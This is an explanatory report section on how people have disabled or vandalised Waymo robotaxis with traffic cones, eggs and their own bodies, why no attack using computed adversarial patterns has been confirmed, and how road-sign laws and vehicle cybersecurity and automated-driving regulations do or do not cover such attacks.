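In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed how to disable robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group opposed the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise. The method was cheap, and a video of a car with a cone on its bonnet publicised their protest in a way that an inconspicuous sticker could not.

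*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, places cones around the Waymo and throws eggs at it. The Waymo stays where it is because its software treats cones as marking an area it must not enter. It correctly recognises real cones and follows a sensible rule, so this isn't an adversarial attack in the technical sense, and better object detection wouldn't prevent it.

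Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police linked the man to about 30 incidents after Waymo began its Denver service in September 2026. His motive is unknown, but he may see robotaxis as a threat to his work, since the Corolla is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. Waymo put its total costs at roughly $2,000.

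Standing in front of a robotaxi or holding on to it can be enough to trap the people inside. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has an entry for 9 May 2026 in which a man grabbed a Waymo's bumper and the car stayed still. Attackers smashed its windows and climbed on it with a passenger inside. The passenger asked remote staff to move the car, but they declined. He said that the glass may have cut him and that he had feared for his life.

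Other people have destroyed the cars. A crowd wrecked an empty Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024, but Fortune (2024) could not establish whether people were hostile to robotaxis or a celebration had got out of control. People also vandalised Waymo cars during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Stationary robotaxis can disrupt a city even without an attacker. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The mayor then contacted the state about the cars' part in the congestion (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). An attacker who wanted mass disruption would therefore only need to make enough cars stop, which is easier than making them crash. Stickers on a few signs would be a poor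 way to do this, because they would affect only cars that passed those signs and misread them.

### No confirmed attack with a computed pattern

A search of news reports up to early December 2026 found research demonstrations but no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using a computed pattern against a self-driving car. The search was limited and did not cover the incident databases. The closest case was Bill Swearingen's patterned Toyota, which he designed to defeat surveillance cameras rather than a driving system.

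This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Anyone in the street can see a cone on a bonnet, but the victim of a successful hiding attack may see only that the car ran a stop sign, and blame the software. Incident databases also depend heavily on what people report, and the entry for the smashed Waymo is based on a single report.

Suppose each attack had a 1% chance of becoming publicly known as an attack. The chance that none had become known would be 37% after 100 attacks and about 5% after 300. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against a large wave of attacks, especially ones that caused serious crashes, because investigators would examine those more closely. It can't rule out a few dozen pranks that had no effect.

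The absence of known cases also fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers have simpler options. People who wanted to interfere with robotaxis were able to do so with traffic cones, eggs and their own bodies.

### Laws against tampering with signs

Laws against tampering with road signs generally apply whether the target is a person or a computer. Section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids anyone without lawful authority to deface an official sign, attach material to it, knock it down or remove it. Adversarial stickers clearly fall under this wording, even if every driver can still read the sign. It is less clear whether a beam of light does, since it attaches nothing and leaves no damage.

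Section 21465 forbids unofficial signs that imitate official ones in view of a highway, which should cover an ordinary false stop sign. It is less clear whether it covers artwork that only a detector classifies as a stop sign, because the law was written with human readers in mind. A phantom pedestrian isn't a sign, so prosecutors would need a more general offence.

In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on or over a road, or to interfere directly or indirectly with traffic equipment, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The court also considers what the accused knew. Someone who knew that an infrared pattern could hide a stop sign from cars could therefore find it hard to argue in their defence that the sign looked normal. The courts would have to decide whether a projected image counts as a thing "on or over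 a road".

These laws can punish an attacker only after an attack, and only if the police can identify the person and the act fits an offence. In Denver, the police had a description of the man and his car's registration, but the district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage. The office said it was still collecting evidence and would look for a legal way to stop him.

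### Vehicle cybersecurity rules

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), administered by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main international regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. Carmakers must meet it to get new models approved in the countries that apply it. They have to assess the risks to each model, test their protections, monitor cars after sale and keep data that can help investigators analyse attacks.

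The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Putting stickers on a sign doesn't tamper with any component, because the camera records the sign accurately and the software runs as designed. The regulation's long list of threats doesn't mention altered signs, projected images or adversarial patterns.

Three entries come close to describing these attacks. The first, listed under threats to a vehicle's external connections, is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". The second is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, but it is listed under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The third is accepting information from an untrusted source. The listed remedy is to verify the authenticity of messages, which works for digital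 messages but not for road signs.

The UNECE regulation also requires carmakers to consider "other relevant threats", so an approval authority could reasonably ask how a car copes with altered signs or other deceptive changes to its surroundings. The regulation does not explicitly require the authority to ask.

ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that the regulation cites in a footnote, has a similar limit. It sets out how a manufacturer should identify threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, judge how feasible and harmful each would be, and decide how to respond. A manufacturer could assess a stickered stop sign this way, but the standard doesn't specify attacks that every car must withstand.

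The same footnote cites ISO/PAS 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when a working system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Altered signs don't fit neatly under either standard. They cause errors in a car that isn't broken or hacked, as low sun does, but someone causes those errors on purpose, as in a hack.

### New rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UNECE forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case, a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It isn't yet in force. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation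 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and road tests and for monitoring after cars enter service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Requirements this broad could cover attacks that alter a car's surroundings, because a car that hits someone after misreading a sign is dangerous whatever caused the error. It is less clear whether manufacturers will have to test for deliberate attacks, which may depend on what each approval authority accepts as a complete safety case.

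The reporting rules may be narrower. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which reportable cybersecurity incidents would include any threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit. It is unclear whether a sticker on a sign would count. A company might have to report a crash caused by an altered sign as a safety problem, but near misses could go unreported.

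China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a level 3 car's driver fails to take over when required, the car must bring itself to a safer state, for example by changing lane. On its own, this requirement protects only against failures the car can recognise, and the car may not recognise a successful attack that alters the scene.
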